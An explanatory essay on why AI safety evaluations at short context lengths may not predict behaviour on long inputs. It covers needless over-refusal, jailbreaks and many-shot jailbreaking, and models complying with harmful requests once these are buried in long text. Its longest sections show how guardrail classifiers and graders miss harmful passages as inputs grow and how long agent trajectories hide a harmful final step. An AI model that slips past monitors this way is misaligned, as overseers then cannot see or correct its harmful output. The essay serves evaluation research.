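# Why short-context safety evaluations may not predict long-context behavior

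## What a safety evaluation at one context length shows

Before releasing a large language model, developers run safety evaluations in which they give it harmful or borderline requests and measure how often it responds in a way they consider unacceptable. People then take the resulting percentage to describe the model in general use, where inputs can be hundreds of times longer than those in the test. Whether it does depends on how the failure rate changes with input length, which can't be determined from a test at a single length.

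Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input when it responds. Tokens are the word pieces that software splits text into before the model processes it. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 300-word request is about 400 tokens. The input includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents. For an agent, a model that works in steps with tools such as web search, it also includes the tools' results so far.

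A model's context window is the most input it can accept. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Some tasks run longer, and Anthropic advertises the earlier Fable 5 as staying focused on them over millions of tokens.

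### From responses to a score

Refusal is the simplest outcome to count, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a way of wording or surrounding a request that gets a model to drop its restrictions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills.

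The rates of refusal and harmful task completion need not add up to 100%, because a model can go along with a request and still produce something useless. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, reports a refusal rate and a separate harm score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent completed. The difference matters more as inputs grow, because a model that loses track of a long input may fail at a harmful task for the same reason it fails at other tasks.

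Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so an automated grader, usually another language model with written instructions, labels most of them. Graders make mistakes. When OpenAI investigated a drop in one jailbreak score for GPT-5.2 Instant, it traced some of the errors to the grader. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that long inputs make grading harder. If a document describes cyberattacks and the model repeats them to illustrate defenses, the response is safe, but a grader that does not account for the document will mark it unsafe. In the *LongSafety* grader, one model role lists the risks in the instruction, another summarizes the document, and a third uses both to label the response. This grader reached 92% accuracy on the paper's test set.

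That figure limits what a score can show. Let p be the model's true failure rate, m the share of real failures that the grader misses, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. With p at 1% and both error rates at 8%, the measured rate is just under 9%, nearly all of it from acceptable responses wrongly flagged. Constant errors of this size shift and flatten a length-response curve (the failure rate plotted against context length) but don't move its rises and falls. But if m or f changes with input length, the measured curve can rise or bend while the model's behavior stays the same.

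### The lengths that tests use

Most safety tests are short. Lu and colleagues describe the usual benchmark as a single query of no more than hundreds of words, and say that AdvBench and SALAD-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, give the model no further context. Hadeliya and colleagues place AgentHarm among evaluations with short prompts. Its public test set has 176 samples, made from 44 tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation. Each task starts with a description and at most a hint and some step-by-step instructions, though the agent's input grows as its tools return results.

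Two benchmarks use longer inputs, and their papers are both called *LongSafety*. Lu and colleagues' benchmark, also named LongSafety, has 1,543 test cases, each pairing text from the web with an instruction likely to cause trouble. The texts average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the name LongSafety for a set of training data and call their test LongSafetyBench. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions averaging 41,900 tokens. When they ran the test, they capped inputs at 32,000 tokens and cut text from the middle of anything longer. Every item over the cap therefore ended up at the same length, and the cut may sometimes have removed the passage that made an item dangerous.

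Hadeliya and colleagues varied context length by adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. They also tried 800,000 tokens on one model.

| Test | Input length | Share of a 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Usual single-query benchmarks, as Lu and colleagues describe them | Hundreds of words | Below 0.2% |
| LongSafety (Lu and colleagues) | About 7,200 tokens on average | 0.7% |
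| LongSafetyBench (Huang and colleagues) | 41,900 tokens on average, at most 32,000 as run | At most 3.2% as run |
| AgentHarm with padding (Hadeliya and colleagues) | 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding; 800,000 for one model | Up to 20%; 80% for one model |

System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, are harder to place on this scale. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% (±0.73 percentage points) of the model's responses were harmless. Anthropic does not give the requests' token lengths or break the result down by length. The margin of error covers only chance variation among requests like those in the set, so it does not apply to requests of lengths that were not tested.

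Anthropic also tests conversations of several turns, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward something harmful, but again gives no token lengths. On child safety, again without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of conversations. (With the claude.ai system prompt, it did so in 100% of conversations.) A conversation offers several chances to fail, but if each turn carried only the single-request risk of 0.1%, it would take about 174 turns to bring the rate down to 84%. Unless the conversations were that long, the extra chances can't fully explain the gap. Other possible causes include the length of the conversation, the user's persistence, and the grading, since each conversation test has its own rubric.

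The same card's table of contents has a long-context heading under the capability tests but none in the chapters on safeguards, agentic safety and alignment. Anthropic lists very long trajectories among the blind spots of its automated behavioral audit, which ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. A model may agree to a harmful action only after many turns of persuasion, and compaction, the summarizing of earlier text to free up room, can change how it acts. Anthropic simulates compaction but describes its coverage of long trajectories as more limited. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's later card for Fable 5.2 under much the same chapter headings.

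The safety and robustness chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) group tests by type, with headings for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), but none for input length. OpenAI says the challenging prompts come from production use and from people deliberately trying to break the model. Prompts from real use vary in length, so the set may well include some long ones, but a single failure rate for the whole set wouldn't show how the model handles them. If 1% of the prompts were longer than 100,000 tokens and the model failed on half of those, the failures would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

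A developer's choice of requests can also make a test specific to short inputs. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI built its static jailbreak test by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its ordinary safety tests, then filtered out examples that all its models had handled safely. Such filtering keeps a test informative at the lengths it uses, but it also removes requests that models reliably handle safely at those lengths, some of which they might handle unsafely at the end of a long document.

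### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a few tested lengths runs as follows.

1. A model's behavior depends on context length.
2. The dependence can change direction, so that the failure rate rises over one range of lengths and falls over another.
3. Safety tests cover few lengths.
4. A failure window, meaning a range of lengths in which the failure rate exceeds the acceptable level, can be narrower than the gap between two neighboring tested lengths.

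Therefore, passing at the tested lengths does not establish safety at the others.

The premises are not equally well supported. The first is supported by Lu and colleagues, who found that all sixteen models they tested were less safe with a document in the input than with the instruction alone. The second is supported by Hadeliya and colleagues, who found that one model's refusal rate rose as padding increased to 200,000 tokens but had fallen again at 800,000. The benchmarks in the table support the third, except for the padded version of AgentHarm. The fourth has the least support, because finding a narrow window requires tests at many neighboring lengths, which the usual benchmarks don't include.

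Passing a set of safety tests at one context length does not prove that a model is safe at other lengths, though the model may be safe at all of them.

Testing a few context lengths is enough to cover a whole range if the failure rate is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction as the context grows. Suppose F(L) is the failure rate at context length L and T is the highest rate the tester will accept, so that a model passes at L when F(L) ≤ T. If F never falls as L grows, a pass at the longest tested length guarantees a pass at every shorter one. If F never rises, a pass at the shortest length guarantees a pass at every longer one. A tester who knows that F is monotonic, but not in which direction, only needs to test the two ends of the range. Anyone who tests two lengths and treats the range between them as safe is assuming monotonicity, whether or not they realize it.

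No evaluation covers every condition, and length has no special status in logic. A pass at one length does not establish safety at another, just as a pass in English does not establish safety in Korean. In practice, though, length varies far more than most test conditions, since the same product accepts inputs of ten tokens and of a million. Lengths also have an order, which makes it easy to assume that the failure rate at an untested length lies between the rates measured at a shorter and a longer one. Nobody makes that assumption about a model's failure rate in Korean from its rates in English and Hindi.

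### Beyond the tested lengths and between them

Some invented numbers help to separate two mistakes that a tester can make. Let the acceptable failure rate be 1%.

| | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 0.6% | 7% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% |

A tester who evaluates Model A at 1,000 and 30,000 tokens will pass it and wrongly extrapolate that result to 500,000. The extrapolation fails even though the trend doesn't reverse, because Model A's failure rate keeps rising as the context gets longer. Testing at longer context lengths exposes the problem.

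Model B passes at 1,000 and 500,000 tokens but fails in a window around 30,000. A tester who tried only the first two lengths and approved everything between them by interpolating would miss this failure. Only a test inside that window can reveal it, so the tester would need to space the tested lengths more closely. Extending the test to a million tokens would not help.

Switching to a longer test can even make matters worse by hiding known failures. Suppose a developer sees Model B fail at 30,000 tokens and replaces that test with one at 500,000, believing that longer tests are stricter. Model B passes the new test but would still fail at 30,000 tokens.

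Extrapolation is the easier of the two to deal with, because the context window limits how long an input can be. A test at the full window takes a lot of computation, but it leaves no longer inputs to extrapolate to. The limit applies even to an agent that works through millions of tokens by compacting its context, since each response still comes from an input that fits in the window. Compaction may change the agent's behavior for other reasons, though.

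A model can pass safety tests at several context lengths and still fail at lengths between them. Tests at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens would miss a failure that occurs only between 12,000 and 90,000, a range that includes much ordinary work with long documents. Adding a test at 30,000 would catch that failure but miss one that occurs only between 40,000 and 90,000. No matter how many lengths testers try, a failure could still occur in a narrow range between them, so they have to base the spacing on an assumption about how abruptly the failure rate can change.

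A tester also cannot isolate the effect of length by comparing published scores from benchmarks of different lengths. In LongSafety, models write free-form responses about web documents of about 7,200 tokens, while in LongSafetyBench they choose among four options after up to 32,000 tokens. If a model scores worse on one, the cause could be the length, the requests, the answer format or the grading method.

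## Context length as a dose, and what changes along with it

Even a tester who uses the same requests and the same grader at every length can't change length alone, because the extra space has to be filled with something. Lengthening a prompt is therefore more like raising the dose of a mixture than of a pure chemical. The harmful request takes up a smaller share of the longer input, and it may also sit farther from the end, among text on another subject, or after many more turns of conversation. If a model fails more often at 50,000 tokens than at 500, any of these changes could be responsible.

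The table lists six of these factors and, for each, a comparison that holds the others as constant as possible. A shot is an example question and answer placed before the real request. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long series of shots in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, to get the model to continue the pattern.

| Ingredient | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
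| Total tokens | The amount of blank text ahead of the request | All the readable text |
| Number of shots | How many shots the prompt contains, with neutral text in place of the rest | Total length |
| Dilution (the shrinking share of the input that is harmful) | The proportion of harmful to harmless text | Total length |
| Position of the request | Where the request appears | The request and the text around it |
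| Relevance of the added text | The subject of the added text | The request, its position and total length |
| Number of turns | How many messages deliver the same text | The text |

Testers cannot perfectly isolate the effect of dilution. If an input has L words, of which h are harmful, the harmful share is s = h/L. Lowering s at a fixed L also lowers h, and lowering s at a fixed h raises L.

### Testing the ingredients separately

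Padding a prompt with whitespace comes closest to changing its length and nothing else. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace to short arithmetic, question-answering and coding problems. Even when the whitespace came first, so that each problem stayed next to its question, accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points for a small Llama model and 17 for a small Mistral model. Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no accuracy on the simplest arithmetic task, even with the whitespace between the numbers and the question. These results show that length alone can impair a model, but because the tasks were ordinary ones, they don't show whether an impaired model refuses more or fewer harmful requests.

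Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, studied dilution by giving three small models numbered lists of sentences from social media and asking which were harmful. When they kept the prompt's length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%, the models found a larger share of the harmful sentences (recall), and a larger share of the sentences they picked were harmful (precision). In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and both measures fell. The added sentences also made the prompts longer, although the researchers describe this experiment as isolating dilution.

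Their results also show that a combined safety score can change direction even when the detection of harm does not. Macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on harmful and harmless sentences, rose until about a quarter of the prompt was harmful, then leveled off or fell. Recall and precision for harmful sentences kept rising, but macro-F1 stopped rising because the models were also flagging more harmless sentences.

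The subject of the added text can matter more than its length. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session with rules, such as never using bullet points, that stood in for security rules. In one condition, the input also contained descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Two of the models were also tested, as a control, with 20 descriptions of monitoring tools that had no cloud or security content. These descriptions were longer, averaging 620 tokens each versus 482, but increased rule-breaking less. Gamage estimates that the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra rule-breaking in those two models.

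Gamage also fitted a statistical model to about 4,000 trials and found that violations increased with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns. This doesn't show whether the volume of text or its content was responsible, because the trials with the most tokens were largely those with the cloud descriptions. At turn five, the average input had 12,623 tokens with the descriptions and 2,639 without them.

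*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tests the effect of turns by giving models an instruction either all at once or spread over two to eight turns. Reliability fell sharply as soon as the instruction took two turns, and spreading it further made little difference, so a straight line through these results would be misleading. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a study of needless refusals, instead keeps the number of turns the same and removes earlier text. Models answered 20 prompts in a row, with either up to four of their earlier responses in view or none. Refusals increased over the turns when the earlier responses were in view, but removing them generally lowered full compliance. Earlier text can evidently make a model refuse needlessly and also help it recognize a harmless request.

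### Dilution and length in LongGuard

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution against length more directly in *LongGuard*. They evaluated 13 guardrails, which are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that a product can block the unsafe ones. They ran two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, giving 15 sets of results. The inputs came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768 (about 44,000 tokens).

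In the main condition, the researchers took a passage with a known label from one of 17 safety datasets and surrounded it with Wikipedia text, after removing any Wikipedia text that a group of guardrails had flagged. The passage's share of the input shrank as the input grew. For example, 100 harmful words make up 39% of a 256-word input but 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. In the second condition, they repeated the harmful passage until it filled the input, so the harmful share stayed at 100% at every length.

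With neutral text around the passage, the average detection rate fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. With the passage repeated, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. Both averages cover the 13 classifiers, using the strict setting for those that have two. The gap between the two rates grew from 9.4 percentage points to 42.4, which suggests that dilution was the main cause, since length alone should have lowered both rates by similar amounts.

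If we divide one fall by the other, length seems to account for about a third of the loss (17.9 of 50.9 points), but this estimate may be too low. A classifier that reads the same harmful passage hundreds of times has more chances to notice it, which should offset some of the loss caused by length. The second condition can't avoid this, because an entirely harmful input must contain more harmful words as it grows.

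A further experiment avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues took inputs of 8,192 words or more and hid parts of them from six of the classifiers. The classifiers flagged 47.8% of the harmful inputs when given the full text, and 70.2% when given only the harmful passage and the standard text around any input. When given an equally small amount of neutral text instead, they flagged 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helped only when the harmful passage remained.

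The classifiers' attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token, fits this account. In the same six classifiers, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs when the added text was neutral, but it did not fall when the passage was repeated. When the researchers increased attention to the passage in a small group of attention heads, the units that compute these weights, detection rose by up to 6.4 points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads didn't help. The gain supports a causal role for attention, though it recovered only a small part of the lost detection.

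The subject of the surrounding text made less difference here than in Gamage's experiment. Wikipedia text on a similar topic to the harmful passage gave detection rates 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than random Wikipedia text. When Chen and colleagues used conversations, code or Chinese text instead, detection still fell by 33 to 41 points across the range of lengths. Detection was also lower in the middle of an input than at its ends, so the researchers spread the passages over five positions at every length.

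### Average and individual curves

The average detection rate declines smoothly with length, but few individual classifiers' rates do. The table shows the share of harmful passages that some of the classifiers detected at five of the eight lengths, with neutral text around each passage.

| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% |
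| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

WildGuard loses most of its detection ability between 1,024 and 4,096 words, while PolyGuard hardly changes. A developer who relied on the average would overestimate WildGuard and underestimate PolyGuard at 4,096 words.

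Chen and colleagues call the decline monotonic, which is true of the average but not of NemotronGuardV2. Its detection rate for harmful passages fell to 17.1% at 4,096 words and then rose to 25.1% at 32,768.

The 8.0-point rise between 4,096 and 32,768 words is unlikely to be due to chance. The main condition has 17,600 harmful samples, 2,200 at each of eight lengths. Each passage appears twice, once surrounded by related text and once by random text, so it is safer to count 1,100 independent passages per length. The standard error of a proportion p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.1 points at 4,096 words and 1.3 at 32,768. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the rise is 4.6 times as large. It is the biggest rise among 150 possible comparisons (15 sets of results, with ten pairs of lengths each), but even after allowing for that, the probability of one this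 large by chance is below 0.1%.

Two other classifiers scored higher at 32,768 words than at 16,384. NemotronGuardV3 gained 2.8 points, or 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance in a table this size. LlamaGuard4 gained 0.3 points.

NemotronGuardV2's rise could also have come from a formatting problem. Chen and colleagues counted misformatted answers as wrong, so if the classifier gave more of them at 4,096 words than at 32,768, its score would rise without better detection. At 32,768 words, 7.45% of its answers were unreadable. To explain the whole rise, about 37% of its answers on harmful passages would have had to be unreadable at 4,096 words. But it labeled 81% of harmless passages correctly at that length, so at most 19% of its answers on harmless passages were unreadable. Formatting could therefore explain the whole rise only if the problem was far more common on harmful passages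 than on harmless ones.

Dilution doesn't explain the rise either, since the passage's share of the input kept shrinking and attention to it kept falling. Whatever the cause, the measured curve changes direction. It doesn't show a failure window between two safe lengths, because the classifier misses three quarters of harmful passages at the longest length and would fail a safety evaluation there.

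Averaging across models can also produce a rise and fall that no single model shows. Suppose Model C's failure rate is 1%, 5% and 5% at three lengths, and Model D's is 5%, 5% and 1%. Neither rate both rises and falls, but their average goes from 3% to 5% and back to 3%. This can't happen if every model's rate moves in the same direction, but models often differ in direction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AgentHarm to compare refusal of single requests with refusal over multi-step tasks in eight models. The two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, but four models refused more in the multi-step version and four refused less. An average over the eight could hide most of that difference. The two versions also had different prompt formats and tools, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding turns.

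### Graders that get worse with length

Even a bend in a single model's curve may come from a grader whose error rates, m and f, change with length. Guardrails do much the same job as graders, so LongGuard gives some idea of how large those changes can be. The table below applies the error rates of one of LongGuard's classifiers, YuFeng-XGuard, to an invented model whose true failure rate rises throughout.

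| Length in words | True failure rate | Failures missed (m) | Acceptable responses flagged (f) | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10% | 17.0% | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 22.5% | 9.3% | 22.9% |
| 4,096 | 30% | 29.9% | 8.8% | 27.2% |
| 16,384 | 35% | 49.9% | 5.7% | 21.2% |
| 32,768 | 40% | 67.6% | 5.4% | 16.2% |

The model keeps getting worse beyond 4,096 words, but a tester would conclude that it is at its worst around that length and then improves. When false alarms are rare, this mistake occurs wherever the share of failures that the grader catches shrinks by a larger factor than the true failure rate grows. In the example, the true rate grows by a third between 4,096 and 32,768 words, but the share caught falls by more than half.

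A tester who knows the grader's error rates at each length can correct the measured rate M. The true rate is p = (M − f)/(1 − m − f), which at 32,768 words recovers 40% from the measured 16.2%. However, estimating m and f requires reliably labeled responses at every length, and the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor. At 32,768 words, LlamaGuard4 detected 7.3% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless ones. With those error rates, the formula divides by 0.059, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate shifts the estimate by 17 points.

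These error rates don't carry over to every kind of long input. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used LlamaGuard4 to grade models under pressure from a persistent simulated user. In one case, it labeled 85% of responses unsafe at the end of the conversations. A grader that caught only 7% of failures could not have produced that figure without very many false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated user pursues a harmful aim throughout, so there is less neutral text to dilute the harm.

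Grading an agent often requires reading its trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge which of two trajectories was better. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The drop was steepest for judges that read both trajectories together and more gradual for models that scored one at a time.

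The judges' accuracy rose and then fell as the number of turns increased. It averaged 58.5% for trajectories of one to five turns, 68.3% for 16 to 20, and 57.5% for more than 30. The type of task may explain part of this, since tasks about unnecessary or unavailable tools averaged only 2.2 turns and so affected the shortest group most. But whatever the cause, a test that used such judges at several lengths could show results that reverse direction as length increases, even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

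Only 51 of the 1,171 pairs concerned safety, and none of those could have exceeded about 22,000 tokens, even counting both trajectories. The drop above 32,000 tokens therefore comes from other kinds of task. For safety, Wang and colleagues report qualitatively that in long trajectories, judges often failed to penalize a harmful final step when it followed a series of successful, harmless ones. This kind of error could make long agent runs look safer than they are.

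A grader that sees only the model's response is less prone to these problems, because its input doesn't grow with the context. Its error rates can still change if the responses get longer or more ambiguous. It also lacks information it may need, such as the document a response draws on. An agent's final response may contain no evidence of a harmful action the agent took twenty steps earlier.

Splitting a long record into pieces and grading each one is a compromise that introduces a bias toward false alarms. Chen and colleagues tried this with six guardrails, flagging the whole input if any piece looked unsafe. With 512-word pieces, the guardrails caught far more harm in long inputs, but they also flagged 35% of harmless inputs at 32,768 words, up from 14% at 256 words, because every extra piece is another chance for a false alarm.

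## How a failure rate can rise and then fall with length

Grader errors can make a model's measured failure rate change direction as inputs get longer, but its true failure rate can change direction too. This can happen even if the model's refusals and abilities both decline steadily with length.

### The shapes a curve can take

The failure rate F(L) is monotonic over a range of lengths if F(a) ≤ F(b) for every pair a < b in that range, or if F(a) ≥ F(b) for every such pair. Showing that a curve is non-monotonic requires failure rates for at least three lengths, with the rate at the middle length either higher than both other rates or lower than both.

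The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* defines a non-monotonic dose response as one whose slope changes sign within the range of doses examined. Whether a curve fits this definition can therefore depend on the range tested. If a failure rate rises up to 30,000 tokens and then falls, a tester who stops at 30,000 will see a monotonic curve.

| Shape | Definition | Example failure rates at five increasing lengths |
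|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Never falls | 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% |
| Threshold | Hardly changes up to some length, then changes sharply and does not reverse | 1%, 1%, 1%, 9%, 9% |
| Plateau | Changes, then stays level | 1%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 9% |
| U | Falls to a lowest point, then rises | 9%, 4%, 1%, 4%, 9% |
| Inverted U | Rises to a highest point, then falls | 1%, 4%, 9%, 4%, 1% |
| Multi-phase | Has two or more separate stretches of change | 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 9% or 1%, 6%, 2%, 2%, 9% |

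Performance can also fall sharply at a certain length and stay low. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.556 to 0.302 when inputs reached 40% to 50% of the model's maximum length, and it did not recover at longer lengths. Testing only the shortest and longest inputs would have revealed the loss but not where it began.

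Curves with several phases don't always reverse direction. *An automated fitting procedure and software for dose-response curves with multiphasic features* includes a cancer drug that inhibited cells in two steps, without reversing between them. The three-phase curves from many-shot prompts therefore need to be checked for reversals before they are counted as non-monotonic. Plateaus need a similar check, because an inverted U looks like a plateau if the tests stop at its top.

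Noise is easily mistaken for a real change of direction. If a model's true failure rate is the same at five lengths, chance will still make the measured rates differ. Assuming no ties, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, and only two of them, steadily rising and steadily falling, have no change of direction. The measured curve will therefore change direction 98% of the time, so the size of the change matters. With 100 different requests at each length and a true rate of 10%, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so a four-point peak is weak evidence of a real change.

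The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real reversal as noise. According to *A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50*, researchers generally delete observations that break a monotonic pattern to fit a standard curve. In one of its examples, deleting them would have hidden that a low dose of an HIV drug stimulated the replication of a mutant virus.

### Refusal and capability

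To do harm, a model has to go along with a request and then complete the task. Let refusal(L) be the share of harmful requests that it refuses at length L, and let capability(L) be its chance of completing the task once it has not refused. Then

harm(L) = (1 − refusal(L)) × capability(L).

This follows from the rule for conditional probabilities, so it holds for any model at any length. The explanation for the rise and fall also assumes that refusal and capability both decline as the input grows.

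*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader that uses a similar multiplication. It gives a refusal a score of zero and scores any other response by how specific and convincing it is. Souly and colleagues had noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced useless answers. One earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. On 1,361 responses that people had rated for harm from 0 to 1, a grader that only checked for refusal phrases scored 0.48 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT grader scored 0.01 too high.

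Here is an invented model for which both components only fall.

| | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Capability | 95% | 90% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm | 5% | 18% | 40% | 28% | 8% |

If the highest acceptable rate is 10%, this model passes at 1,000 and 512,000 tokens and fails at the three lengths between them. It does five times as much harm at 32,000 tokens as at 512,000, but a tester who measured only refusal would see it get steadily worse with length and conclude that 512,000 was the most dangerous.

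The harm rate peaks at intermediate lengths because it can't exceed either the compliance rate or the completion rate. At short lengths, the model complies with only 5% of requests, so the harm rate is at most 5%. At 512,000 tokens, it completes only 10% of the tasks it attempts, so the harm rate is at most 10%. Between those lengths, neither rate is as restrictive, so the harm rate can be higher.

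Harm rises as length increases if the share of requests not refused grows by a larger factor than capability shrinks. Between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, that share quadruples, from 5% to 20%, while capability falls by only a twentieth, so harm rises. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the share grows by a factor of 1.4 but capability halves, so harm falls. A model that already complies with half of all requests can at most double that share, whereas capability can shrink by any factor.

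A model's capability(L) can fall without any loss of skill if the mix of requests it attempts changes. Suppose half the requests are easy, with a 90% chance of completion, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. If the model refuses every hard request at a short length, its measured capability is 90%. If it attempts everything at a longer length, the figure drops to 60%, even though its skill hasn't changed. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) also measures usefulness only among responses where the jailbreak worked, but compares it with the same model's performance before it had any safeguards. Running the model without safeguards at every length would show how much of the drop comes from length itself.

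### Completed harm in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave four models 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, first alone and then with long, harmless text on a related subject. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with one of a set of stock phrases. They also used a trained classifier to judge whether the model had fulfilled the request.

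The last column of the table divides each change by its standard error, treating the 80 requests as independent samples at each length.

| Model | ASR, request alone | ASR with long text | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +35.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +18.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +6 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | −3.5 | −0.4 |

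For Llama and Qwen, the loss of refusals clearly outweighed any loss of capability, which matches the rising side of the invented curve. The change for Gemini could easily be due to chance.

Mistral's results resemble the falling side of the curve. Its non-refusal rate kept rising as the text got longer, but its ASR fell by about three requests out of 80, which could also be chance. Even if the ASR had stayed level, a rising non-refusal rate would mean Mistral was completing a smaller share of the tasks it did not refuse. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a loss of capability. Mistral's ASR also had less room to rise, since the model already fulfilled 58% of the requests when they were given alone.

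None of the four models shows a clear rise followed by a clear fall as length increases. The best evidence for the fall comes from an experiment in which Shah and colleagues kept the input at 20,000 tokens and moved the request. When the request was between a quarter and halfway through, Qwen2.5 refused least often but also completed the least harm. The researchers suggest that the model was overlooking the request, and so neither refused it nor carried it out. In Llama, non-refusal and completed harm both fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end.

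Overlooking the request can't explain a rise in harm, though. Suppose a model that notices a harmful request refuses it 90% of the time and completes 90% of the rest. If it always notices, its non-refusal rate is 10% and its harm rate is 9%. If it notices only half the time, its non-refusal rate rises to 55%, because the grader counts an answer about something else as a non-refusal, but its harm rate falls to 4.5%. Llama's ASR more than doubled, so the model must have still read the requests well enough to fulfill them but become less likely to refuse.

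Shah and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to context length. But their control experiment suggests that the subject of the text also matters a great deal, since adding unrelated web-page code affected Llama much less than adding text related to the request.

### Learning the wrong task first

A second mechanism applies when the added text contains examples. A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. More examples usually help, but sometimes the first few make performance worse. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call this early ascent because the error rate climbs before it falls. GPT-3's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

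Their explanation starts from an ideal learner whose training tasks fall into clusters. Each task is a linear function, so the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. Tasks in the same cluster have similar weights and inputs. As examples arrive, the learner updates its estimates of how likely the task is to come from each cluster and what the task's weights would be if it did. It then predicts using the average of these weight estimates, with likelier clusters counting for more.

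With few examples, the choice of cluster dominates, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. As more examples are added, the adjustment comes to dominate, which they call task learning. As an invented example, suppose that one cluster multiplies the input by 1 and another by −1, and that the task in the prompt is to multiply by −0.8. With no examples, the learner gives the clusters equal weight and multiplies by 0, which is off by 0.8. If the inputs in the first examples look like those of the first cluster, it may multiply by 1, which is off by 1.8. After many more examples, it learns to multiply by −0.8.

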